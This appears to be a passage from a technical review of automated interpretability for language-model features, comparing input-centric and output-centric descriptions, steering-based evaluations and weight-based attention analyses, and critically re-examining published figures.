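Describing some features well requires both the text that activates them and their effect on output. One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Neither fact is a good description by itself, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

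They tried two main ways of combining the evidence. In the first, Ensemble Raw, the explainer receives the five passages with the strongest activations and the token lists, under separate headings for input and output. It then writes one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what the feature does. The sample answer in the prompt describes a neuron that is active on verbs ending in "-ing" and promotes words about movement. This is a better example than a purely topical answer because it covers grammar and describes input and output separately.

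In the second, Ensemble Concat, the explainer writes a separate description from each kind of evidence, and the researchers concatenate them. They also asked a language model to merge the descriptions into one, but the results were worse in all their tests.

For Liu and Deng's "among" feature, an explainer given the raw evidence could identify that the feature promotes "among" and that "among" follows many of the marked words. It could then leave health statistics out of the description. Joining two finished descriptions would keep the health statistics and add "among", so the reader would have to work out which part to believe.

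### A hundred pairs of descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared input-centric descriptions from Neuronpedia with output-centric descriptions from VocabProj for 100 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Half of the features came from the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to, and half from the MLP layers, which contain the neurons.

| Relation | Share | Meaning |
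|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both descriptions name much the same thing |
| Composition | 23% | They name different aspects that make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens suggest a broader concept than the activating text |
| Different | 13% | They have no clear connection |

With 100 features, the 95 percent interval for the share of similar pairs is about 32 to 51 percent. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison includes only descriptions that passed both the input and output tests. A feature like L4_12420, which has clear promoted tokens but no visible pattern in its excerpts, would probably fail the input test. So the features on which the two methods disagree most are the least likely to appear in the table.

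One example of composition is a layer 19 feature that Neuronpedia describes as "References to political events and milestones". VocabProj's description is about days, weeks, weekends and months. Both could be right if the feature is active in political news and promotes words for when things happened. Neuronpedia's input-centric description would then summarize the topic of the passages where a date is likely to come next.

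The abstraction cases give less support to the idea that output evidence makes descriptions narrower. In one of them, VocabProj produced a description about birdwatching and ornithology, including observing, spotting and recording species. An explainer that reads a list of bird words is unlikely to mention anything except birds, and the list doesn't show where in a sentence the feature is active.

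Another layer 19 feature, from the "different" group, suggests that explainers can add topics to token lists too. Neuronpedia's description mentions notable locations, organisations and events. From the projected tokens, GPT-4o-mini wrote about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation, with themes of identity in literature or philosophy. The TokenChange description mentions the term "general" and its context. The VocabProj list plausibly contained words such as "general", "purpose" and "self", which the explainer interpreted as philosophy. If so, this is the same mistake as describing "forever" as eternal states, and adding evidence about output did not prevent it.

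### Reviving dead features

An input-centric method can't describe a feature that is never active in the collected text. Such features, called dead features, make up as much as 29 percent of some SAEs for Gemma 2. VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe them, since neither needs activating text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for inputs that activate dead features. They sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each feature, Google's Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the output-centric descriptions, and the researchers made another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They counted a feature as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

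They report that this worked for 491 residual-stream features (62 percent) and 85 MLP features (9.1 percent). They describe a sample of 1,850 features split equally between the two types, but these figures imply about 792 residual-stream features and 934 MLP features, or 1,726 in total. With 925 of each type, the residual-stream share would be 53 percent and the MLP share would hardly change. Some features may have dropped out of the analysis. The difference between the types is large in either case.

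One success is a layer 23 feature that VocabProj describes as gaming, with a focus on players and game mechanics. A line based on this description, about player agency and branching narratives, activated the feature, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about games and players.

Most revivals are weaker evidence that the description is right. In 73 percent of all revivals (423), the successful prompt was only the marker that opens a text followed by one token from the list. Sentences written by Gemini succeeded in 12 percent (70). Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no control in which they tried tokens from another feature's list, so it isn't clear how many features would have responded to any unusual prompt. Some features may also respond to the token's position rather than its meaning, since a given rare token seldom comes right after the opening marker in ordinary text.

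The result shows that "dead" often means only that a feature was inactive in one collection of text. When Paulo and colleagues changed the collection, most of their inactive features became active.

### Early layers and features without words

VocabProj's descriptions match the model's output poorly in early layers and improve gradually towards the last layers, as one would expect if later layers transform a feature's contribution before it reaches the output. Syntactic features for word forms and basic grammar are most prominent in the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so VocabProj may be least reliable for many of the features that a topical description would miss.

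Both methods also depend on the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the methods may struggle with features that words don't express naturally, such as positional features. Voita and colleagues support this with their finding that strongly positional neurons promote no meaningful set of tokens. An explainer that must find a theme in a list of such tokens will probably invent one. For positional features, researchers would do better to measure activation at each position and give the explainer the result.

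A short list of a feature's most promoted tokens can be misleading even when the feature does act on the vocabulary. About 33,000 of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space. If a feature promotes all of them, the top 50 may look like an arbitrary set of words. The top tokens of one GPT-2 feature suggest that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full list shows that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

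Longer lists are not always better, however. Bricken and colleagues compared features for Arabic script in two separately trained models. The features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their effects on the logits correlated at only 0.23, because many small effects on other tokens looked like noise. An explainer given thousands of tokens would have to separate that noise from real patterns. It might be easier to test the full list against prepared sets, such as tokens in capitals, past-tense verbs or punctuation, and give the explainer the sets that stand out.

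### What Neuronpedia shows its explainers

Some of Neuronpedia's methods now show the explainer which tokens a feature promotes, but others do not. *oai_token-act-pair*, an older method based on Bills and colleagues' work, uses only text and activation strengths. A version from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, adds the most promoted tokens and an instruction to leave out phrases like "phrases related to". Two further methods, *np_max-act-logits* and *np_acts-logits-general*, show the ten most promoted tokens along with 24 tokens of text around each of the strongest activations. But *np_max-act* omits the promoted tokens, and people have used it with explainers as recent as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It therefore helps to check which method produced a Neuronpedia description before relying on it.

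Seeing which tokens a feature promotes can help a model describe it. One GPT-2 feature was active in a sentence that begins "A man walks out of a branch of". OpenAI's o3 described the feature as relating to photo captions, based on the promoted tokens, most of which were photography terms. This would have been hard to guess from the sentence alone.

In early layers, the list of tokens a feature promotes can be useless. One layer 5 feature of Gemma 3 27B promotes fragments of words in Arabic, Telugu and other scripts. The explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, generated reasoning that said these tokens might be misleading and then proposed one pattern after another in the activating text. Neuronpedia published this reasoning in place of a description. For another feature, an explainer's output treated the variety of the promoted tokens as a sign that the feature was "more structural" than a single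 category of meaning. This inference is sensible and goes against a general preference for topics.

These methods show only promoted tokens, so an explainer can miss the main effect of a feature that works mostly by suppression. A Neuronpedia page for a layer 20 feature of Gemma 2 2B gives the description "Articles/code/data", which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote with the promoted tokens available. Seven of the ten most suppressed tokens are forms of "value", including "valued" and the Spanish "Valores". The strongest suppression is −0.65, compared with 0.48 for "asking", the first promoted token. Making "value" less likely seems to be a large part of what this feature does, but the explainer's input did not include the suppressed tokens.

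## Steering tests of input-centric and output-centric descriptions

If "Articles/code/data" is a good description of that layer 20 feature, strengthening the feature should make Gemma 2 2B write about articles, code or data. The list of suppressed tokens suggests that the model would instead use the word "value" less. Researchers can check such predictions by steering, which means setting a feature's activation to a chosen level while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Steering can catch errors that detection and fuzzing miss, because it tests a description against the feature's effect on the output.

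### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. It used the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues first tested the input side. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which made up the top 0.6 percent of the whole set. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fit the description.

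On average, 64 percent of the words that fit a description activated the neuron it described, and 50 percent of the words that activated the neuron fit the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Grammatical descriptions failed in the same way. A neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not on "herself", and it was active in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

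These descriptions had high simulation scores because the simulation test used only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the test can expose the error is about 0.5 percent.

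For the causal test, they swapped a neuron's value between two inputs. GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron takes the value it had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In general, for a neuron a and two inputs b and s, the description passes if

M(b, with a set to its value on s) = M(s)

where M stands for the model's answer.

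Swapping a single neuron rarely changes the model's answer, so the researchers swapped many at once. They chose neurons described as responding to numbers, verbs, times or places. These topics account for 27 percent of all the descriptions. The model was given tasks such as converting miles, putting a verb in the past tense or naming a country's capital. The researchers ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1 percent, then 6 percent, and so on up to all of them.

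Neurons that ranked highly by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answers about as often as neurons picked at random, except for numbers, where they did so somewhat more often. The third ranking, which used no descriptions, selected neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others. These neurons had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by this ranking accounted for 80 percent of the effect of swapping every neuron.

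The third ranking also relied only on input, so GPT-4's descriptions can't have failed simply because they left out the neuron's output. Many of them were probably wrong about the input. A list of promoted tokens might not have helped much, because a neuron can pass the swapping test by carrying information about a year to later layers without promoting any particular word itself.

### Scoring a description by the text it predicts

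Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. This definition doesn't mention the input, so a feature that is easy to describe by both its input and its output would also count. Their "reputation" feature, with its detection score of 0.6, is easy to describe only by its output.

They built a separate procedure to describe and score such effects.

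1. They take 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where it is active.
2. For ten of these prompts, they strengthen the feature at the last token and record which next tokens become more probable. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the prompts and these tokens and writes a short description, such as "numbers".
3. For the other 30, the subject model writes up to eight tokens normally and up to eight with the feature strengthened.
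4. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how probable the description is as a summary of what the passage contains in an amplified amount.

The intervention score is the average increase in the log probability of the description:

S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

Here x is a prompt, z is the description, i is text the model writes with the feature strengthened, g is text it writes normally, and E is an average. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.01 after steered text, that pair contributes ln 10, or about 2.3.

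A feature can get a high score just because the researchers pushed it very hard. A model that writes "reputation" over and over is easy to describe, and almost any direction will produce some such repetition if it is strong enough. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering:

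D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) log [ P(t) / Q(t) ]

P(t) is the normal probability of token t and Q(t) is its probability under steering. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. In the invented model with the tokens "her", "him" and "the", the feature raised "her" from 0.33 to 0.87, and the divergence was 1.04. Halving the added logits would reduce the divergence to 0.31. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues search for the steering strength that brings the average divergence to within 10 percent of a chosen target.

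In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of ordinary input-centric descriptions. Features whose inputs were harder to describe had effects that were, on average, slightly easier to describe. The intervention scores were clearly higher than those for a random SAE or for descriptions shuffled between features, so the score measures something about the feature.

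Some features with poor input-centric descriptions have describable effects, so a low fuzzing score doesn't make a feature meaningless. But the correlation is so slight that a low score is little help in predicting whether a particular feature has such effects. Even a correlation of −0.2 would account for only 4 percent of the variation in intervention scores. The pattern also doesn't hold in every layer. In early layers, nearly all features had low intervention scores, and in layer 41, the last one, there was little correlation, which Paulo and colleagues could not explain.

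The scorer's prompt may also favor topics. The scorer has to identify what a passage contains an "amplified amount" of, and the sample answers are Asia, numbers, "she/her pronouns", and fruits and vegetables. This wording suits a feature that promotes words about reputation much better than one that makes the model end a line early. The explainer is also never given the tokens that a feature suppresses.

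### An input test and an output test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested input-centric and output-centric descriptions of the same features in both directions. They used 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first five than for the other five.

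In the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens at each of four steering strengths set by KL divergence. This gives 12 short texts. Steering two random features gives two more sets of 12. GPT-4o-mini then reads the description and all three sets and must pick the set that matches. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

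A description that names only a topic can pass the input test fairly easily. Suppose the explainer describes the invented feature, which is active on "that" after a reporting verb, as "legal proceedings". Gemini would write five sentences about courts, and the description would pass if just one of them contained "the witness said that" and the five neutral sentences contained nothing similar.

The table shows the percentage of Gemma's features whose descriptions passed, averaged over layers. The figures are from *Output-based feature description evaluation on Gemma-2 Residual SAE features* and three companion pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. "Raw" means Ensemble Raw and "joined" means Ensemble Concat.

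| Evidence for the description | Residual stream, input | Residual stream, output | MLP, input | MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| Text and VocabProj, raw | 66.9 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 38.6 |
| Text and TokenChange, raw | 67.0 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 46.2 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange, raw | 53.1 | 63.0 | 24.3 | 46.6 |
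| All three, raw | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| All three, joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

The 95 percent interval for each figure is about ±2 points. Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test, and descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test. Gur-Arieh's summary post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, calls this unsurprising. Each method did better on the test that measures the kind of evidence its explainer was given. TokenChange has a particular advantage on the output test because it collects its evidence by clamping the feature, much as the test does.

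The output scores are less impressive after correcting for guessing. If the judge can identify the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/3. For the residual stream, k is about 24 percent with descriptions from activating text, 35 percent with VocabProj and 50 percent with all three joined. For MLP features, it is only 3 percent with activating text and 25 percent with all three joined. So input-centric descriptions of MLP features gave the judge almost no information about the steered text, and even all three descriptions joined usually didn't give it enough to identify the answer.

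Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually. This may be part of the reason, but holding the KL divergence fixed should already make up for a small effect. The steered text may also have been less coherent.

Combining the evidence improved scores on both tests. Promoted tokens would be expected to improve the output score, but they also raised the input score for the residual stream by about ten points. One likely reason is that a sentence containing the promoted word usually contains the words that lead up to it. If Gemini is told that a feature promotes "among", it will write phrases like "rates among women", and "rates" may activate the feature.

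The joined descriptions did best on the output test but badly on the input test for MLP features, where they scored 31.6 percent against 55.7 percent for the raw version. Two of the three descriptions in each joined version came from promoted tokens and probably led Gemini to the wrong words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that long descriptions help on the input test and concise ones on the output test. This doesn't fit these results well, since three descriptions together are likely to be longer than the one or two sentences of the raw version. A joined description may do well on the output test because the judge needs only one of its three parts to match.

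They also suggest using VocabProj and TokenChange instead of activating text to save compute, since the two together scored within 3.5 points of it on the input test for residual stream features. For MLP features the gap was 26 points, so the suggestion doesn't apply there.

### Where the pattern breaks down

The results for Llama are less favorable to output-centric descriptions. Wizwand lists the output scores for Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream and, on another page, for the Instruct version's neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the neurons' input scores.

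| Evidence for the description | SAE features, output | Neurons, input | Neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Activating text, best of several descriptions | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, raw | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, joined | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

The figures from Gur-Arieh and colleagues contain exceptions to their summary, where they write that output-centric methods win the output test for every model and that combining all three methods consistently beats any single one. For the SAE features, activating text beat VocabProj by 7.6 points on the output test and tied with TokenChange. For the neurons, VocabProj alone scored slightly higher than any combination.

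The high input scores for neurons don't mean that neurons are easier to describe. An SAE feature is usually at zero, so if a description is irrelevant, both groups of sentences will tend to average zero and the description will fail. A neuron nearly always has some activation, so one group will average higher than the other, and an irrelevant description will pass about half the time.

The second row is evidence on whether scoring causes wrong descriptions. The research organisation Transluce had an explainer write several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. This raised the input score by 4.2 points and the output score by 2.1 points, though the output gain is within the uncertainty of the comparison. So choosing descriptions by how well they predict activations didn't make them worse at predicting output.

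Gur-Arieh and colleagues admit that the output test is fairly noisy and that the input test's pass-or-fail result may oversimplify how a feature behaves. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the FADE evaluation framework, point out that the field lacks standard methods for checking whether features are valid.

### Choosing features that can be steered

A correct description of the inputs that activate a feature may still be useless for steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores to find the features that steer well. Both scores use the 20 tokens that rank highest in the feature's vocabulary projection.

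The input score takes passages on which the feature is strongly active, finds the most active token in each, and counts what share of these tokens are on the list of 20. The output score comes from steering the model after the neutral prompt "In my experience,":

S_out = P(steered) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

Here p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest as the next token, r is its rank, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The bracketed term is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is close to a single token's gain in probability.

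Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model and close to zero in the last third, and output scores were the reverse. Both were low in between. Few features scored high on both.

One layer 8 feature is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model write "school school school", as if the last word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. With the right amount of steering, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

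The input and output scores are narrower than their names suggest. A feature gets a high input score only if the tokens that activate it are also the tokens it promotes. The "weather" neuron in OPT would probably have an input score of zero, because it promotes "patterns" and "conditions". People seldom write the same word twice in a row, so a feature that predicts the next token will seldom promote the token it is active on. This makes it not very surprising that few features scored high on both. The output score could also miss features with diffuse effects. If a feature slightly promotes every token that begins with a space, no single token gains much probability.

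To test whether the output score helps, Arad and colleagues steered the features on 50 prompts and counted how many of the listed tokens appeared in each text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Random selections of the same size brought no significant gain. Selecting by output score still helped within the later layers, where the average without selection was about 0.8. But the output score and the token count both depend on the same 20 tokens, so a strong relationship between them is expected.

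AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent check. It pairs each feature with a concept and rates whether the steered text includes the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. These are the combined scores for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
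| Only features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features improves steering two to three times, but they compare their best scores with AxBench's original ones. Scores were already much higher when they repeated the test without selection, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that rates the texts is unstable. Compared with that repeat, selection improved the score 1.9 times in layer 20 and only 1.2 times in layer 31. The selected features also cover fewer concepts, since dropping a feature drops its concept. Simply asking the model for the concept was still about twice as effective.

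*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), a newer paper, reports similar results. It compares several steering methods and tasks, and finds that the features whose activations correlate most with a behavior are not the best set for steering it. It also finds that features with similar directions steer about equally well, possibly because an SAE has split one concept between them. If so, tests that steer one feature at a time may understate the effect of a group of related features.

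### Steering beyond normal strength

All the tests on SAE features push features to strengths, or into contexts, that may never occur when the model runs normally. For their output score, for example, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the strongest feature in the prompt. This could produce an effect that the feature doesn't have in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues had largely avoided this problem by giving each neuron a value that it takes on another input.

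Holding the KL divergence fixed doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Every feature must then change the output by the same amount, so a feature with a small natural effect must be amplified much more. In the invented three-token model, a feature whose normal effect has a divergence of 0.01 would need to be about 11 times as strong to reach a divergence of 1. In a real model, later layers may respond very differently to an activation that large. The test would then show what the feature can do but not how much it matters.

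The context in which a feature is steered also matters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp the feature at every position after a prompt like "I think", where it would often be inactive. Paulo and colleagues start steering at a token where the feature is already active. This seems a better choice because the rest of the model is then in a state that normally goes with the feature.

Effects at high steering strength aren't always artefacts. The "primary" feature made the model write "school" repeatedly, and "school" is a likely word after "primary", so the steered text probably exaggerated what the feature normally contributes. The possibility of artefacts also matters less to someone who wants a description in order to steer the model, since they will be using unusual strengths anyway, than to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

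Setting a feature to zero where it is normally active would be a more natural test. Paulo and colleagues describe a way to do this that adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that removing the feature is the only change. A good description of an output feature should predict which tokens become less likely.

### Output scores and the explainer's prior

A better output score is good evidence that the explainer lacked information. GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds of description for the Gemma features, and those based on promoted tokens usually predicted the steered text better. The instructions also differed and may explain some of the difference in scores, but the difference in evidence is the most obvious explanation.

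This doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini had a prior for topics, since even an unbiased explainer can't report tokens it wasn't shown. In the "trade war" example, both partial descriptions are topical, and adding the output evidence replaces one topic with a better one.

The output test might even reward a bias toward topical descriptions. The judge has to recognise a feature's effect in 12 short texts, some of which may be close to gibberish. More frequent mentions of war are much easier to detect than a shift toward past participles, so a topical description could do better than a more accurate grammatical one.

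Researchers could separate these possibilities by sorting the features by the kind of pattern they follow before the test, then checking whether an explainer given both types of evidence still names topics for the syntactic features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report scores by layer and component type, but not by kind of pattern.

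## Analyses of model weights, and features that direct attention

Any bias in an explainer will affect how it sorts features by the kind of pattern they follow. Researchers can instead sort features by analysing their weights, which are fixed and so can be studied without activating text. This analysis can reveal roles that the other methods miss. In particular, some features mainly affect which earlier tokens the model takes information from, and neither a topic nor a list of promoted tokens describes these features well.

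### Queries and keys

A language model moves information between tokens through attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query and a key, two lists of numbers of the same length. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far and takes most of its information from the tokens that match best. The share of attention that token i receives is

α_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

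where q is the query, k_i is the key of token i and d is the number of entries in each.

Suppose a feature is active on pronouns and contributes (2, 0) to one head's query. The text so far contains a name, a verb and a comma.

| Earlier token | Key | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | (3, 0) | 4.24 | 0.93 |
| Verb | (1, 2) | 1.41 | 0.06 |
| Comma | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.01 |

The head takes nearly all its information from the name. The model's next words depend on whose name it is, so the feature promotes different words in different texts. A vocabulary projection might show only noise, and TokenChange could miss the effect because it averages over random prompts. "Pronouns" would be an accurate input-centric description, but it omits that the feature directs the head's attention to a name.

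A feature can direct attention and also have a topic. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, point out that an attention score is a single number, so it doesn't show how the two tokens interact. To study the interaction, they compare keys that match a query in one property with keys that don't, while holding everything else constant. They applied this method to heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct that select the list items in a requested category. If a feature helps a head select fruit, a good description would include both the topic, "fruit", and the fact that the feature makes the head attend to fruit.

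### Four projections of one feature

Liu and Deng multiply an SAE feature's encoder column (which reads) and decoder row (which writes) by the model's weights, giving four projections.

| Projection | Side of the feature | Model's weights | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Encoder column | Input embeddings | Tokens that activate the feature |
| Output tokens | Decoder row | Output matrix | Tokens that the feature promotes |
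| Query | Decoder row | A head's query matrix | What the feature makes the head attend to |
| Key | Decoder row | A head's key matrix | Which queries attend to a token where the feature is active |

The output projection is essentially the calculation behind VocabProj. The query and key projections use the heads of the next layer.

The two token projections would be redundant if a feature's encoder column and decoder row pointed in the same direction and the model used one matrix for input and output tokens. Gemma 2 uses one matrix. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the encoder column and decoder row averages about 0.8, and only about 0.55 in early layers. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices, and the similarity is much lower throughout.

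### What counts as "semantic"

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens in a projection form a coherent cluster. This doesn't mean that the feature has a topic. A feature that predicts "among" could qualify, because "among", "Among" and "amongst" are similar tokens. Three measures decide whether the tokens form a cluster:

- String similarity compares the spelling of each pair of top tokens. It is one minus the number of single-letter edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Run" and "runs" score 0.75.
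- Cosine similarity compares the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model.
- Entropy measures how evenly the feature's scores are spread over its top 100 tokens. It is low if a few tokens dominate.

A feature has to pass a threshold on all three. In the two Gemma models, about 24 and 26 percent of features pass on the output projection, and 25 percent pass in each model on the input projection.

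These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. They set each one by hand at the median of a representative layer, such as layer 27 for the output projection in Gemma 2 9B, because the scores have no natural gap between good and bad clusters. Half of the features in that layer therefore pass each measure. If the three measures were independent, 12.5 percent would pass all of them, and if they ranked the features identically, 50 percent would. A result of about a quarter is within that range, so it is weak evidence about how many features have coherent tokens.

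Whether a feature passes the entropy threshold on the input side depends on especially small differences. For Gemma 2 9B the threshold is 4.60496, while 100 equal scores would give 4.60517, so the median feature in the representative layer spreads its weight almost perfectly evenly over its top 100 tokens.

The test doesn't determine whether a feature is topical, positional or syntactic. An invented feature that promotes "signed", "melted" and "walked" passes with a string similarity of 0.39, far above the thresholds of 0.15 to 0.20, although it promotes a verb form. A feature that promotes ")", "]" and "}" scores zero because the tokens share no characters, although it just as clearly promotes closing brackets.

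Liu and Deng also asked a language model to judge whether a feature's top five tokens share one coherent meaning. The instructions were to count variants of a word and "a tight semantic family" as coherent, but not punctuation, code symbols, very common words, or words that share only a few letters. The judge would therefore reject the brackets and the verb forms. Agreement between this judge and the three measures supports using the measures for words and topics, but not for formatting or grammar.

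They also run a causal test of the output side by setting a feature to zero on a prompt that ends at the token where the feature peaks. This removes what the feature's decoder row adds to the activations. They treat the results as causal support for the output projection. This ablation can't test the input projection, because it changes what an active feature does and not what activates it. The judge is the main independent check on the input projection.

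### Early and late features

The thresholds are the same for every layer, so comparisons between layers are more informative than the overall percentage. In both Gemma models, the share of features with coherent tokens is high in early layers, falls in the middle layers and rises towards the end.

The output projection probably finds the early group because Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. A feature that closely resembles an input token therefore also resembles that token's row in the output matrix. The projection may list the tokens an early feature responds to rather than those it eventually promotes, which would help explain VocabProj's poor results in early layers.

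In Llama 3.1 8B, the U-shape splits into two groups. Early features have coherent tokens on the input projection, and late features have them on the output projection. Near layer 13, fewer than 3 percent of features pass on either projection. An early Llama feature can respond reliably to one word and still have a decoder row that matches nothing in the output matrix. A researcher who used only the output projection would see unrelated tokens and might conclude that the feature has no meaning.

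### Query specialists and key hubs

To find features that direct attention, Liu and Deng compute a score for every pair of features, with one as the query and the other as the key:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

They then convert each query feature's scores into shares of attention over all the SAE's features. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive more than 95 percent of its attention. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it an average of more than 25 percent of their attention. The criteria differ because a query's shares add up to 100 percent, while a key can receive attention from any number of queries.

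The table gives the average share of features per layer that meet each criterion, along with the share at a lower threshold.

| Model | Query specialists (95%) | With a threshold of 50% | Key hubs (25%) | With a threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 59.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 72.8% | 6.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 2.2% |

More than half of Gemma 2 9B's features count as query specialists, but a feature can qualify in any of the next layer's 16 heads. Almost none would qualify on their average over all heads. Some features qualify by attending mainly to themselves. Excluding these cases lowers the share, but many specialists remain.

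The calculation may also make attention look more concentrated than it is in a running model. Liu and Deng rescale each feature as if it made up the entire activation, but in real text it shares the activation with many others. If the invented pronoun feature contributed (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), the name's share of attention would fall from 0.93 to 0.73. They found that rescaling hardly changes the order of the features, with average rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.985 across the sampled layers. This supports comparing features with each other, but the number of features above a fixed threshold depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

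Another difference has the opposite effect. In real text a feature competes for attention with perhaps a few hundred active features, but here it competes with all 16,384 in Gemma's SAE or 32,768 in Llama's. Liu and Deng suggest this is one reason for Llama's low figures. They also suggest that a larger SAE splits one role among several features, each with a fraction of the original score. However, their derivation ignores the rescaling, which would restore each fraction to full size if the split features pointed in the same direction.

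### Where attention features are found

Liu and Deng report that features take part in attention most in the middle layers, where coherent token clusters are rarest. The counts of query specialists and key hubs roughly support this, although the number of hubs in Gemma 2 9B peaks twice, in layers 3 to 10 and 26 to 32.

Liu and Deng's other measure is less convincing because it averages each query feature's scores over all keys before the scores become shares of attention. Adding the same number to all of a query's scores changes this average but leaves the attention unchanged. They use this fact to explain why Llama's scores are almost all negative, but it applies equally to Gemma, whose positive scores in the middle layers they treat as a sign of strong interaction.

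A comparison between the two roles has a similar weakness. In Gemma and in Llama's later layers, features without coherent tokens have somewhat higher attention scores than features with them. In Llama's early layers, features with coherent input tokens have higher scores. The groups overlap a great deal, and the comparison uses the ten highest scores before they are converted into shares. The comparison fits the idea that some features without a clear list of tokens work through attention, but failing the cluster test is a poor predictor of whether a feature works this way.

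### Removing attention features

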